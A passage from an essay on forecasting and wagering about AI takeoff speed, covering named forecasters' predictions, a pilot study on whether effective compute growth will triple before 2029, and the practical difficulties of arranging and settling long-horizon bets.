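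Barnett also updated his forecasts openly. After the breakthrough on the MATH benchmark, he put his chance of winning the 2026 bet at about 50%, although he worried that losing would damage his credibility. His loss was weak evidence about takeoff speed, because he had chosen benchmarks on which he thought believers in both fast and slow takeoff would expect AI to do well. He moved his median date for a radical transformation of human life from about 2070 to 2047, but still expected a large gap between good test scores and economic change.

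### Forecasts still open

In a pilot study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked only eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The exact question was whether effective compute would grow by as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. A yes would favour the experts by 2.5 to 1, and a no would favour the superforecasters by 1.15 to 1.

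The study also asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only slightly, to 20.5%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and about 1.03 for the experts. The experts' forecasts may have changed less because they already expected AI to do this. Better scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, would barely change either group's forecasts, since many forecasters already expected AI to master it by 2027.

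Settling the question will be hard because effective compute has no agreed measure. The study relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge when two models are equally capable, and somebody would have to convene it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the result depends heavily on the baseline. If Anthropic's models keep improving at their recent rate of about 26 points a year, they will gain 52 points in two years. Six years at the earlier pace of 14 points a year would be 84 points, so the rate of progress would fall well short of tripling. But before reasoning models the pace was only about 6 points a year, or 36 points over six years, and against that baseline the rate would more than triple. The index doesn't cover the whole period from 2018, so neither answer is reliable. The panel should publish its estimate for 2018 to 2024 now, before anyone knows which estimate will favour them.

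The panel will also need confidential data, because relying on public reports could lead it to the wrong verdict. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Erdil gave two forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. If no AI surpasses the best experts by the end of 2028, the first forecast resolves to no, with a Brier score of 0.04. A yes would require an independent panel to find that AI had surpassed experts in an agreed list of fields, and that AI's own research had caused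 the acceleration. Without the second condition, forecasters could argue about whether to count steady human-led progress that reached the same level.

Lifland and colleagues make a similar forecast with an earlier date. They give a probability of 35% to 65%, depending on the author, that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Erdil's probability for that date should be about 20% at most if he expects such AI only through an intelligence explosion. Few disagreements about takeoff will produce as much evidence so soon. If such AI arrives by then, the most confident author will have given that outcome at least 3 times the probability Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 2.3 times the probability that author did (0.80/0.35).

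Patel also changed his forecast that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. To be scored, both forecasts need probabilities, and "a couple of years" needs a date. Christiano's new warning of a "material risk" of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, which Mowshowitz quotes, can't be scored either, because it gives a time frame but no probability.

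### Why bets on takeoff are hard to arrange

The most obvious problem with betting on a takeoff is the payout. The winner can't be paid if a takeoff kills everyone, and the winnings hardly matter if it makes everyone rich. People who expect a takeoff soon therefore have little to gain from a bet that pays out afterwards. Few people accepted Barnett's terms, which surprised him, but their reluctance isn't good evidence that they doubted their own forecasts.

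The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky solved part of this problem by having Caplan pay first. Yudkowsky has to pay him back with winnings if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Such a bet works like a loan. Suppose someone receives $100 now and owes $200 in eight years if the world survives. An ordinary $100 loan at 5% interest would require repaying $148 by then, so the bet is a good deal only for someone who thinks the world has more than a 26% chance of ending first. Several commenters on Barnett and Besiroglu's post replied that people who expect doom could borrow more money at lower rates elsewhere. The lender also has to trust that the borrower will still have the money in eight years.

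Long bets are unattractive even setting aside the risk of catastrophe. The person who took Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet risked $1,500 to win $500, a return of 33% over almost eight years, or less than 4% a year. Traders in the Olympiad market also complained about locking up their money.

Finding a disagreement to bet on is also surprisingly hard. Yudkowsky named events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including a company spending $10 trillion to train one model and average programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect either before AI became dangerous.

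Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about whether the world economy would double in four years before the end. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky could win a bet on this early if growth reached 50% in one year after being below 10% the year before, because there would no longer be time for a slow takeoff. But he found this unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky would be paid only shortly before the end.

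Even a clear bet can include conditions that are hard to judge. Someone who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet wanted it cancelled if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for months to evaluate it, and asked whether that counted as slowing down. Nobody was sure, since OpenAI had also developed the model very quickly.

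Besiroglu proposed replacing one long bet with a series of two-year contracts. This lets people collect their winnings while the money is still useful and fix bad wording before the next round. It works best for milestones expected before takeoff, such as a measured speed-up in AI research. Both sides need to state a probability for each contract, because accepting even odds shows only that someone's probability for the outcome they bet on is above 50%.
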